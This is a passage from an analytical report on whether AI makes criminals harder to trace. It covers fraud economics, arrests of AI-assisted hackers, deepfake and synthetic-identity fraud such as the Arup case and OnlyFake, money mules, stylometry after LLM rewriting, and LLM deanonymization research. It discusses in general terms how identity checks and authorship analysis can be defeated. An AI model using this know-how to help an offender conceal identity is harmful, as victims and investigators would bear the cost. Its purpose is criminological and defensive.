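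Charging rates can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. In England and Wales, the share of crimes with a victim, excluding fraud, that led to a charge fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022. It has since risen to 7.3%, even as AI use has spread. According to the Law Gazette article, the weak response to fraud is due to decades of underfunding. In a January statement, the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences (2026) listed AI as one strain on the justice system, along with overseas offenders and the volume of digital material, but it didn't separate their effects.

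### When hiding is worth more than working faster

How much a criminal gains from concealment depends on his existing risk of punishment, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fraudster makes $2,000 from each fraud and considers the punishment as bad as losing $50,000. If his chance of punishment is 1%, the expected punishment is $500, which leaves him a net gain of $1,500. Perfect concealment would raise this to $2,000, while committing ten frauds with the same risk each time would raise it to $15,000.

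Now suppose his chance of punishment is 40%, perhaps because he lives near his victims and uses his own bank account. The expected punishment is $20,000, so he loses $18,000 per fraud on average. Committing more frauds adds to his losses, and he can profit only by making himself harder to trace. Even a tool that made each fraud ten times as lucrative would just let him break even.

| | 1% chance of punishment | 40% chance of punishment |
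|---|---|---|
| One fraud | $1,500 | −$18,000 |
| One fraud, perfectly concealed | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Ten frauds | $15,000 | −$180,000 |
| Ten frauds, perfectly concealed | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Somewhere between 1% and 40%, concealment becomes worth more than volume. Call the takings from one fraud Y, the cost of punishment f, the chance of punishment p, and the increase in volume k. An offender who hides perfectly but commits one fraud gains Y. One who commits k frauds without hiding gains k(Y − pf). The two are equal when

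p = (1 − 1/k) · Y/f

With the figures above, that is 3.6%. Germany's clearance rate is below that for cybercrime committed from abroad and far above it for domestic cybercrime. This suggests that an attacker abroad would rather have the extra volume, while one inside the country would rather be harder to trace.

The comparison is rough, because many suspects the police identify are never punished. The threshold also depends on the assumptions. If the fraudster counted punishment as a loss of only $10,000, he would prefer volume until the risk reached 18%.

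Concealment is also rarely perfect. Cutting the fraudster's risk of being caught from 40% to 20% would still leave him with an expected loss of $8,000. The risk would have to fall below 4% for the fraud to be worth committing. Where the risk is high, AI that removes only some traces may not change his decision, although it would still help him if he went ahead.

Offenders abroad faced little risk of being caught even before AI. The legal commentator Rozenberg quotes Fisher's warning that even people who have never considered breaking the law "may be tempted when the prospect of detection and punishment is remote". AI may tempt more such people by making fraud easier.

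### Risk over many offences

A small risk matters more to someone who keeps offending. If the police have a chance p of catching him each time, and each offence is independent of the others, the chance that they catch him at least once in n offences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An offender who runs a 1% risk of being caught each time has a 63% chance of being caught at least once over 100 offences, compared with 9.5% if the risk is 0.1%. Concealment that saves our fraudster just $450 on a single fraud could therefore determine whether he can keep committing fraud. But if AI also lets him commit 1,000 frauds instead of 100, his chance of being caught rises back to 63%, even at the lower risk per fraud.

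Real offences are not independent, because investigators can link them. In England and Wales, the bureau that reviews fraud reports can combine hundreds of them into one case if it thinks the same people are responsible. German police ran 34 central investigations in 2025, up from 25 the year before, so that one team could collect the evidence from many similar attacks. One covers at least 86 attacks in Germany by SafePay, a group that encrypts victims' files for ransom. A mistake by the attackers in any one of these might help police identify the people behind them all.

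The formula can also exaggerate the risk. At 2% per offence, it gives a foreign hacker an 87% chance of being identified within 100 offences, which is hard to believe. The risk is probably very uneven. Some hackers are careless or live in countries that cooperate with German police, and they account for most of the solved cases. Others may be able to offend as often as they like with almost no risk, so AI concealment is of little use to them.

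### What gave suspects away

A few public criminal cases involve suspects who used AI, but arrest announcements often omit which clue came first.

In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no professional background in computing, for making ransomware with the help of free chatbots. They were already investigating him for something else, and found the program when they examined his devices. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence that October. AI helped him write a program that he probably couldn't have written alone, but it neither hid him nor exposed him. The traces on his devices were evidence against someone the police had already identified.

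Two later Japanese cases involved teenagers. In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys, aged 14 to 16, whom they accused of using other people's login details to obtain mobile phone contracts from Rakuten Mobile. The boys had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve their program. In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club that exposed the data of about seven million customers. He too had allegedly used ChatGPT for help with programming. This help may have made the attacks possible or just quicker. We can't tell from the arrests whether ChatGPT's records helped the police, but using it didn't prevent the boys from being caught.

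A US case comes closer to concealment. In December 2025, prosecutors accused the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter of crimes against a government contractor that had just fired them. Muneeb allegedly deleted about 96 databases of government information and, about a minute after deleting one of them, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. This was a request for help hiding what he had done, and it became evidence against him. The brothers would have been suspected anyway, because they had just lost their jobs and one of them still had access.

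AI did not stop the police from identifying a suspect in any of these cases, and there is no sign that they first learned a suspect's name from an AI company's records. The same seems to be true of U.S. v. Hoehner, in which the suspect's remarks to an undercover agent identified him. Four hacking cases and one about child abuse images are too few to estimate how often offenders are caught, and three of the four hacking cases come from one country.

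Other recent investigations show that offenders who take much more trouble to hide can still leave traces. In Austria, police investigated a group that had emailed more than 300 false bomb threats. The suspects were four Germans aged 16 to 23. The group used encrypted platforms, anonymous internet services and several other ways to disguise its members. The Bundeskriminalamt says its specialists identified some of them by analysing the group's technical infrastructure and following its cryptocurrency payments. Its account doesn't mention AI, and using a chatbot to write the threats would not have removed either trail.

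The BKA describes similar weaknesses in criminal services. The cryptocurrency exchange eXch advertised that it didn't check its customers' identities or keep logs, but German police found its servers, decrypted the disks and seized about €34 million. When police shut down Nulled and Cracked, two large online marketplaces for cybercrime, they secured email addresses, IP addresses and messages from about ten million user accounts. They also identified eight people who allegedly helped run the sites, and arrested two. A criminal who writes his own malware with AI no longer has to buy it on such a marketplace, so AI could remove that trace, unless he still sells stolen data there.

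Police cannot always arrest a suspect they have identified. At the request of American and Swiss authorities, police in Thailand arrested four Russians accused of belonging to the ransomware group 8Base. Police probably could not have arrested them in Russia, and better AI would not have changed which country they were in.

### The cases that are missing

Solved cases give a misleading picture of how well AI hides criminals because they leave out everyone it hid. Suppose 1,000 hackers use AI, and it protects 900 of them so well that the police never find them. The other 100 make mistakes, and the police catch ten. Anyone who studied those ten arrests would find a mistake in every one and might conclude that AI protects nobody.

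Some of the missing cases are visible from the victims' side. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in that the security company Huntress investigated in June 2026. The intruder logged in with stolen details and ran a script to map the victim's network. The script had needlessly elaborate code, colourful output, a placeholder where the server's name should have been, and the words "FULLY FIXED" in its title. Huntress concluded that a language model had helped to write it, but the article doesn't name a person or group behind the break-in.

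The script was also unique, so antivirus software that looks for known code would have missed it. A hacker who gets a new script for every break-in leaves no shared code that could link the break-ins.

In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that someone had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. It describes the attacker only as Chinese-speaking. An unidentified attacker like this wouldn't appear in a collection of solved cases, but that doesn't mean AI kept them hidden, since police also fail to identify most hackers who don't use it.

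Police are also more likely to learn about AI use after they have caught someone. They knew Hayashi had used chatbots because they had his devices. An unsolved case may show no sign of AI, especially if the offender used it only for planning or translation. Solved cases will therefore be overrepresented among the crimes known to involve AI, and AI users will look easier to catch than they are.

Solved cases could still be useful if police recorded the first clue in each. If AI lets offenders work without accomplices and avoid distinctive writing, for example, an accomplice or a writing style should be the first clue in a smaller share of solved cases involving AI than of similar cases without it, while payments and servers should be the first clue in a larger share. This difference would show which traces AI removes, but not how many offenders got away.

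## Synthetic identities in fraud

A fraudster needs an account to receive money, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange usually checks a customer's identity before opening one. If he passes as someone else, police may trace the payments to the account but not to him. A *synthetic identity* is a false person built from invented, stolen or AI-generated details, documents, faces or voices. Helping to build one is probably the most direct way AI can make an offender harder to trace.

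### How an identity check works

Banks call these checks *know your customer*. They vary between companies, but an online check can have up to four parts.

| Part of the check | What the company looks at | What AI can fake |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A picture of a passport or driving licence | A realistic picture of a document that never existed |
| Live face | A selfie or short video, compared with the photo on the document | A moving face that matches the photo |
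| Database match | Whether official or credit records contain this name, birth date and number | Very little, since the records belong to someone else |
| Device and behaviour | The phone or computer, its location, and how the customer uses the account | Little, since a false face doesn't change any of these |

The document check is weak because many companies accept a scan or photograph, as the US Justice Department notes in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, its announcement of the conviction of a man who sold false documents. A forger then needs only a convincing picture and doesn't have to reproduce the paper or the security features that a bank clerk could check by touch or by tilting the document towards the light.

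AI helps less when a company checks an applicant's details against databases. An invented person has no tax record or credit history, however realistic the face looks on camera. A real person's name and identification number will pass, but that person may later get a letter about the account and discover the fraud. A generated picture is therefore most useful to a fraudster when the company checks little else.

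Some banks also recognise existing customers by their voice on the phone. The City of London Police, which leads the police response to fraud in England and Wales, has had reports from victims who believe criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security.

### Deceiving a victim and hiding from a bank

The pensioner fraudster uses two false identities, one to deceive his victims and one to open his bank account.

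The first identity helps the fraudster take the money, which is mainly capability uplift. It doesn't hide him much better, because fraudsters who write their own letters don't use their real names either. The second identity hides who received the money, so it is mainly concealment uplift. Official figures on AI-related fraud can include both, so a rise in them may have nothing to do with how hard offenders are to trace.

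### The fake finance chief

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with people who appeared to be colleagues, including the firm's chief financial officer. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes police as saying everyone on the call except the employee was fake. The fraudsters made the fakes from video and audio they found on YouTube.

The employee worked in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. According to The Standard, the fake finance chief spent most of the call telling him where to send money and ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters also used text messages, emails and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five local accounts.

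AI made the deception more convincing, but criminals were posing as executives long before deepfakes. The usual version, *business email compromise*, needs only an email that seems to come from a manager or a supplier. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from it at $3.05 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $30.3 million of that, or 1%. Some victims won't have noticed that AI was involved, but a plain email is evidently still enough to deceive many companies.

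The deepfake did little or nothing to conceal the fraudsters. It hid their faces, but an email wouldn't have shown their faces either. The YouTube videos were also of little use for tracing them, as is the case with the social media photographs used to make fake intimate images.

The fraud came to light because the employee realised he had been cheated and went to the police. The police had arrested nobody when they announced the case in February, and the South China Morning Post reported in mid-2024 that they were still investigating. If the organisers have escaped, it may be because of what happened to the money after it reached the five accounts, rather than the quality of the fake.

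### Workers under other people's names

North Korean IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The jobs bring in wages and can also give them access to the companies' computers. Unlike the Arup fraudsters, they have to keep up the false identity for as long as they hold the job.

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) describes how these workers use AI to invent identities, improve stolen photographs and pass video interviews with deepfakes. TRM Labs sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and checking customers, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. The FBI describes false job applicants in general in a similar way. In some interviews, the lips on screen don't quite match the voice, or the applicant coughs while the face doesn't move.

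Much of the scheme relies on older methods. The Justice Department prosecuted Didenko, a Ukrainian who had such workers as clients. Their employers paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and much of that income was recorded by the US tax and social security authorities under the stolen names of real Americans. A stolen name passes a database match without AI. The scheme also used a "laptop farm", a place in the United States where helpers keep the computers that employers send out, so that the worker seems to be in the country.

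AI supplies a face and voice to go with the stolen name. Without it, the worker could refuse video calls and lose some jobs, or pay someone to appear in his place, which would add another accomplice who could inform on him. AI therefore gives him some capability and some concealment, but the concealment mostly keeps the employer from detecting the fraud. Once the employer finds out, investigators can learn little from the false face about who was behind it, but they may still recognise the scheme as North Korean.

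In May 2024 US authorities seized Didenko's website and redirected its visitors to the FBI. Polish police arrested him, and he was in American custody by the end of the year. He later pleaded guilty. The workers he had helped were not in court with him. A better deepfake would not have protected Didenko, because his business was a public website, and it would not have made the workers safer, because their government already protected them.

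TRM Labs attributes about $600 million in stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea in the first half of 2026, or 61% of everything stolen worldwide. Nearly all of the $600 million came from two attacks that began by deceiving people. If that attribution is right, false identities helped the attackers get in but did not stop analysts from identifying the state responsible.

### A shop for false documents

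OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of false identity documents, is a better example of concealment because its main purpose was to hide customers' identities. Its Ukrainian founder, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026. The Justice Department says customers used the site to make at least 10,000 false documents between about 2021 and 2024. They could choose driving licences from all 50 US states and passports from dozens of countries, and order up to 1,000 documents at a time. The pictures could look like scans or like snapshots of a document on a table.

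Nazarenko began forging passports without AI. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes him editing them pixel by pixel in his grandfather's flat, where one good forgery could take a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them in with the details a customer typed. He added generative AI only when it became widely available. According to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of Cox's interview, the AI generated faces and backgrounds to make the pictures look real.

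Ordinary software therefore seems to account for most of the time saved. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention AI, although news reports usually call OnlyFake an AI service. A second prosecution suggests that templates can support a similar business. The Justice Department accuses a man in Bangladesh named Hasan of selling digital documents between 2021 and 2025, including a US passport template for $12. OnlyFake charged about $15 for a finished document.

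Selling pictures of IDs instead of plastic cards also removes a trace, with or without AI, because a customer who downloads a picture doesn't have to give a postal address. James Watt of Indianapolis made more than 30,000 false driving licences and other cards between 2019 and 2023, according to the Justice Department. His customers mostly paid in Bitcoin, but they had to upload photos of themselves and give a postal address. Anyone who seized those orders would have had a photo of each customer and an address where they might be found.

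Generated faces do help criminals hide in a new way. A customer of Watt's wanted a card to carry around, so it had to show his own face. Someone opening an account online could use a stolen photo, but it would belong to a real person who might complain or whom the bank might already know. A generated face belongs to no real person, but it is less useful when the bank also asks to see the customer's face move.

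In February 2024 Cox used an OnlyFake document to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Antipov, citing former employees, reports that OKX tightened its checks after Cox's article. Nobody has published the share of OnlyFake's customers who got an account, so we don't know how often the documents passed.

The number of documents is also uncertain. Prosecutors put the minimum at 10,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site. At $15 each, that would be 80,000 documents, or more if customers bought in bulk at a discount. The site may have sold far more than 10,000, or the cryptocurrency it took in may have risen in value.

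### How the seller was caught

Antipov reports that Cox's article about OnlyFake frightened Nazarenko so much that he destroyed his laptop, deleted his personal email and bought a new phone. The same month, a group of UN experts wrote to tell him that North Korean IT workers had been using his documents to sign up to freelance job sites, social networks and payment services. He refused to give the experts the information they asked for.

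Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a blog post based on the indictment, lists five purchases that undercover FBI agents made in May and June 2024, including a fake US passport and a fake Social Security card. A customer service worker advised one of the agents on how to use the documents at cryptocurrency exchanges. A business that sells to strangers can't easily keep out the police, however well it hides its owner.

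Nazarenko also left a payment trail. Although he sold false identities to thousands of people, he converted his cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange account in his own name. It isn't clear whether the FBI first identified him through that account, but it would have been strong evidence once they were investigating him.

Romania extradited OnlyFake's creator in September 2025. He faced up to 15 years, but in June 2026 the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports. Watt, with his 30,000 cards, got three years' probation. Light sentences like these make concealment less valuable to the sellers.

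OnlyFake is the only one of the three cases in which police are known to have caught the person in charge. But he ran a shop, and was a helper, like Didenko, in the frauds his customers went on to commit. Convicting him did not by itself identify any of those customers. Cox writes that the site inspired copycats and that the FBI shut down some of its competitors.

### Following the money

A criminal who uses a false face to open a bank account still leaves other evidence with the bank. A victim's payment has to pass through at least one account. In the Arup case it went to five, and each of the banks would have had the name given by the account holder, the dates and amounts of the transfers, and details of where the money went next. Banks can also see which device a customer uses to log in, and a camera may film anyone who withdraws the money in cash.

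Criminals have traditionally kept their own names off accounts by recruiting other people, known as *money mules*, to let them use theirs, often for a share of the money. Some mules know they are helping criminals, while others think they have found a job. Mules are real people with real documents, so they pass identity checks easily, but police can find them and ask who recruited them.

AI can replace the mule with a person who doesn't exist. An invented example shows what that might be worth. Suppose a gang spreads its takings over five accounts. Each account held by a mule has a 20% chance of leading police to the organiser, while each account in a synthetic identity has a 5% chance, because only the device, the withdrawals and the later transfers can give him away. If the accounts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one leads to the organiser is

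five mules: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

three mules and two synthetic identities: 1 − 0.8³ × 0.95² = 54%

five synthetic identities: 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Replacing only some of the mules with synthetic identities helps the organiser fairly little, because any remaining mule can still expose him. He gets most of the benefit only if he needs no mules at all, which means passing every identity check. The benefit is also smaller if the mules know nothing useful. A student who lent his account to an anonymous contact in a chat group may be no more help to the police than a synthetic identity. In that case, AI mainly saves the gang the trouble and cost of recruiting him.

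### Where false identities meet the payment trail

The best evidence that criminals already use AI at this stage comes from TRM Labs. It has seen criminals on forums sell AI-made sets of identity documents for opening exchange accounts, along with services that defeat live-face checks. Some customers want a new account, while others want to unlock cryptocurrency that an exchange has frozen as suspicious but may release if the account holder proves his identity. TRM Labs adds that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned of such a service in a 2024 alert about deepfakes.

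A false identity helps criminals move money into or out of an account, but not with the transfers in between. Criminals often send stolen cryptocurrency through a series of services that exchange one currency for another, and TRM Labs has not seen AI used for this step in ransomware cases. Software already automates it, so AI would add little. The hard part is turning the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because the criminal then needs either an account with an identity check or a money mule.

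Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, where it stays even after a criminal closes his accounts. TRM Labs says investigators increasingly follow money through several steps to the exchange where someone cashes it out. They have a suspect if the account there is in a real name, as Nazarenko's was, but if it belongs to a synthetic identity, they can trace the money without learning who took it. TRM Labs earns its money from this kind of tracing and may overestimate how often it works, but however often that is, a false identity doesn't remove the transfers from the ledger.

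AI may thus affect tracing mainly at a single step, the exchange's identity check. That could still matter a great deal, because one missing name can make the rest of the trail useless. How often that happens depends on how many exchanges rely on a picture and a short video to verify customers, and on whether the criminal makes a mistake elsewhere, such as logging in from home.

### What the official figures count

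The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. The City of London Police has figures for two consecutive years.

| Source and period | AI-related reports | Reported losses | What counts as AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | 22,364 | $893.3 million | The complaint contains a reference to AI |
| City of London Police, 2024–25 | 193 | £1.2 million | The victim identified AI as a factor |
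| City of London Police, 2025–26 | 956 | £9.6 million | The victim identified AI as a factor |

The FBI's figure is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of it and often involves fake videos of celebrities or long conversations written by chatbots. Investment fraud also dominates the British reports. In both countries, then, most of the AI that victims describe was used to persuade them to hand over money.

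Both definitions depend on what the victim noticed and chose to mention. A pensioner who gets a polite letter can't know that a chatbot wrote it, so the figures probably leave out a lot of AI use. The FBI notes that total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but we would also expect the gap if most investment fraud still worked without AI.

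The FBI's definition can also exaggerate AI's role in fraud, because a complaint counts if it refers to AI at all. For example, a victim might mention that he asked ChatGPT whether the offer was genuine. TRM Labs found that references to AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, but reports in which AI was part of the scam had grown only about 13-fold. Even that smaller group includes frauds that only claim to sell AI, such as a fake "AI trading" program, where the fraudster may not have used AI at all.

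The difference in wording may be one reason the FBI's total is 23 times the British one, far more than the difference in population would explain. The fivefold rise in the British figure is also hard to interpret. Criminals probably used AI more, but victims also heard more about deepfakes and may have become quicker to suspect them. The police were moving to a new reporting system at about the same time, which could have changed what people wrote down.

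### Why the figures miss concealment

A fraud victim sees the identity the fraudster showed him, but not the one the fraudster showed the bank. If he sends his savings to a fake investment company, he may report the celebrity in its video, but he can't know whether a money mule or someone using an AI-generated face opened the account that received his money.

The FBI also assigns each complaint only one type of crime, so an investment fraud that used a synthetic identity to collect the money would be recorded simply as investment fraud. AI-related identity theft, the category that sounds closest to concealment, came to 460 complaints and $1.6 million. But that category mostly measures how often people noticed that someone had used their details, and a wholly invented identity has no real owner to file a complaint.

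The figures also do not include how investigations ended. Companies that sell identity checks publish counts of deepfakes and forged documents, but these cover only the attempts the companies noticed and do not show whether anyone found the person responsible.

Banks and exchanges can measure this better than victims can. They know which accounts received money from a reported fraud, and they could check the original applications to see how many were opened by mules, how many with stolen identities, and how many with invented ones. Police could then record how often each kind of account led them to an organiser. The count would include only the synthetic identities that the bank eventually recognised, though, and the most convincing ones may still look like ordinary customers.

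## Authorship evidence when a model rewrites text or code

A fraudster who collects money through a false identity still has to write to his victims, and his writing can identify him. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie while they were travelling the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists detected the impersonation because his semicolons had a different grammatical function from hers (Zeng and Nini, 2026, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*).

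A language model can now rewrite an email in seconds so that it no longer sounds like its author. But language models can also help identify who wrote a text, so AI could make some authors harder to trace and others easier.

### How writing points to a writer

Investigators compare the disputed text with writing they know is the suspect's. They look at word choice, spelling, grammar, punctuation and recurring mistakes, and at small words such as "of" and "but", which most people use without thinking. Software can do the same by counting short runs of letters and words. Newer programs turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person have similar lists.

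Forensic scientists express the strength of a match as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | suspect wrote it) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

To get the odds that the suspect is the author, they multiply this ratio by the odds from all the other evidence. Suppose the spelling and phrasing of a threatening letter are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote it. If 100,000 people could have written the letter and nothing else points to him, the chance that he did is

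1,000 / (1,000 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

About 100 other people would probably match the style as well as the suspect does. But if the police have already narrowed the possible authors to ten people, the same evidence makes it 99% likely that he is the author. Style is therefore usually more useful for testing the case against a suspect than for finding one.

Rewriting weakens the evidence by reducing the likelihood ratio. If a chatbot's changes cut the ratio from 1,000 to 10, the chance that the suspect is the author would fall from 99% to 53% with ten possible authors. With 100,000 possible authors, the chance would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the police couldn't have charged him on the style evidence alone even without the chatbot's changes.

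### What rewriting removes

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) measured how much of an author's style survives when an AI assistant rewrites a text to make it clearer and more professional. They used blog posts, work emails and news articles written before generative AI. Software learned each author's style from other texts, then tried to pick the author of a new text from a list of 20 to 50 people.

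*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* used a harder task, in which general-purpose models had to name the author of a single text without a list of candidates or web access. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the texts to disguise the author's style, and repeated the test.

| Writing | How the author was identified | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
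|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | Style software, 50 candidates | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | Style software, 20 candidates | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | Style software, 25 candidates | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidential peer reviews | General-purpose models, no list | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | General-purpose model, no list | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Short stories | General-purpose model, no list | 18.6% | 15.8% |

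Rewriting hardly affected the software's accuracy on news articles, because each journalist covered a particular subject that the software could recognise even after the style had changed. Blog posts and emails range more widely, so the software depended more on style and lost most of its accuracy. Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect.

Having more texts helps investigators less once a model has rewritten them. In a test with 20 bloggers, Malik and Awan's software always found the author when it had eight original posts. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. That is still ten times the accuracy of guessing, so a gang that sends hundreds of rewritten letters may not have removed every sign of who wrote them.

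These results may exaggerate the protection, because the software had learned only from each author's original writing. An investigator who suspected that a chatbot was involved could also use one to rewrite the suspect's known texts, then compare those versions with the disputed text. But a determined offender might hide authorship better than an ordinary writing assistant does. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attempts to disguise an author defeated verification software 92% of the time in the attacker's best result.

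The pensioner fraudster might write in his own language and have a model translate the letter. Translation replaces all his words, so it probably hides his style at least as well as rewriting does. But Malik and Awan didn't test translation, and they say that studies in more languages are needed.

How much he gains also depends on whether anyone could have recognised his style. If he has never published anything under his own name, police have nothing to compare his letters with until they find him. In the arrests described earlier, the known clues were things like devices, payments and careless remarks, not prose style.

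### Writing as somebody else

An offender could also use AI to imitate a particular person, to deceive a victim or throw suspicion on someone innocent. This seems harder than hiding who wrote a text. Zeng and Nini gave the OpenAI model GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages and tweets, and asked it to rewrite other texts in those people's style. Established methods of checking authorship rejected the imitations. Some rejected them more reliably than real texts by other people, partly because the model used a wider range of words.

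Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models on product reviews by 100 people with consistent styles. Most of the models struggled to imitate those styles, and the best one copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples. An investigator could notice the copying, but a victim who gets an email in his manager's usual phrases might not. Neither study tested the more elaborate methods a well-resourced attacker might use, and Alperin and colleagues reported success rates of up to 78% for impersonation.

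Both studies found that the models left patterns of their own in the text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that such patterns could become evidence. On their own, though, they would identify only the tool.

### Code and malware

Programmers also have habits in how they name things, arrange their programs and reuse their old code. Malware analysts look for these habits, along with spelling mistakes and the language any comments are written in, usually to identify a group rather than a person.

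Much of this evidence can be missing even without AI. In Zorz's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), the analyst Lindsay Kaye explains that compiling code into a finished program removes the comments. Messages that the program displays or records survive, and their grammar may survive too.

Software that matches malware to known hacking groups also makes mistakes, especially when the malware comes from a group that wasn't in its training data. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) tested this by leaving one group at a time out of the training data. ("APT", or advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for a skilled group that targets particular victims.) The software should have left the omitted group's samples unattributed, and it did so for 64% of the samples from one group, 34% from another and none from a third.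 It wrongly matched the rest to groups in its training data.

AI can change a programmer's style, but code is harder to rewrite than a letter because it still has to work. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alter programs to confuse software that identifies authors, and found it difficult to keep the programs working. Newer models probably break less code, but they may also be better at identifying programmers. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports promising results from using language models to work out who wrote code.

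When AI writes malware from scratch, the code may contain little personal style. The security company Arctic Wolf studied 22,331 malicious files from February 2025 to February 2026 that showed signs of AI use, such as comments that read like a tutorial. It warns that these signs look the same whether the author is a state-backed group or a beginner, which blurs differences that analysts used to rely on.

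The files also contained clues to their authors. Some had comments in Russian, Portuguese or Turkish, and these language groups tended to make different kinds of malware. Other authors had left the chatbot's name in a file name, or left in source references that it had inserted while searching the web. These clues point to a community or a tool but don't identify a person, and comments in Russian don't prove that the author is Russian.

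Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks. This low share doesn't show that AI hid the other authors, because the company gives no comparable figure for malware written without AI. Arctic Wolf thinks most of the files came from unknown or less skilled people, who may have no earlier code to match. The sample also leaves out files from anyone who removed the signs of AI.

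Many malware samples that use AI may never have harmed anyone. Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 such samples and found that only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's main security product. Most of the others were experiments, security tests or files from researchers, so nobody had much reason to look for their authors.

Sophisticated malware is also a less reliable sign that a government is involved. According to Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives*, a single experienced developer with AI can now do work that once took a coordinated team.

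Working at scale may restore some of this evidence. Kaye investigates advertising fraud, where campaigns that once used tens of apps now use hundreds. The apps look mass-produced and share technical features, so analysts might be able to link them. But if two gangs use the same model, their apps could also share features, and analysts might mistake the two gangs for one.

### Finding people by what they reveal

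A rewritten message usually keeps the facts the author wanted to convey. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to connect pseudonymous accounts to real people from facts like these. A model read a person's posts and summarised what they revealed, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby. Software then compared the summary with those of thousands of other people and shortlisted possible matches. A model chose the best match or none, and the researchers kept only the matches they were confident enough in.

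Lermen and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies, and *precision*, the share of its answers that are right. In the best case, they reached 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with close to zero for the best older methods.

Their main test used 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, so the researchers knew the correct matches. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match them to the profiles again. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. An older method, based on one that had identified Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1%.

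Other groups were harder to match. In one test, the researchers treated Reddit users' posts in a general film forum and in more specialised ones as if they came from different accounts, and could match only 8.5% of the users at 90% precision. The rate rose from 3% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

In a smaller experiment, an AI agent searched the web for the people behind 338 Hacker News accounts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per account. Lermen and colleagues say a human investigator could do the same work, but it might take hours. At that price, police could check accounts that would never have justified a detective's time.

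Changing the style of a text gives little protection against this method, because the model's summary has already discarded most of the author's wording. If a man writes that he repairs boats in a small town and has just adopted a greyhound, a chatbot can reword the sentence, but it will still mention the boats, the town and the dog. The suspect in U.S. v. Hoehner revealed his identity through facts of this kind, and a chatbot could have polished every message without hiding him. A chatbot could also leave out such facts, but the offender would have to recognise which ones could identify him.

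The results probably overstate how well the method would work on criminals. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people may reveal more than truly pseudonymous users do. Forum users who already worry about what they tell a chatbot may be just as careful about what they post.

### The one in ten

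At 90% precision, one in ten of the system's matches is to the wrong person. In the test with 89,000 accounts, that would mean about 540 correct matches and 60 wrong ones. A stricter cut-off reduced the errors to one in a hundred matches, which would leave four or five wrong ones, but recall fell to 45%.

A wrong match is likely to look convincing because the system selects people who resemble the author. The wrong man may well have the same job, live in the same city and share the author's hobbies. If a detective then learns that the man repairs boats, as the author does, that doesn't confirm the match, because it may be why the system selected him. The detective needs a different kind of evidence, such as a payment or login record that connects the man to the account.

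Precision also depends on how many of the authors are in the database at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

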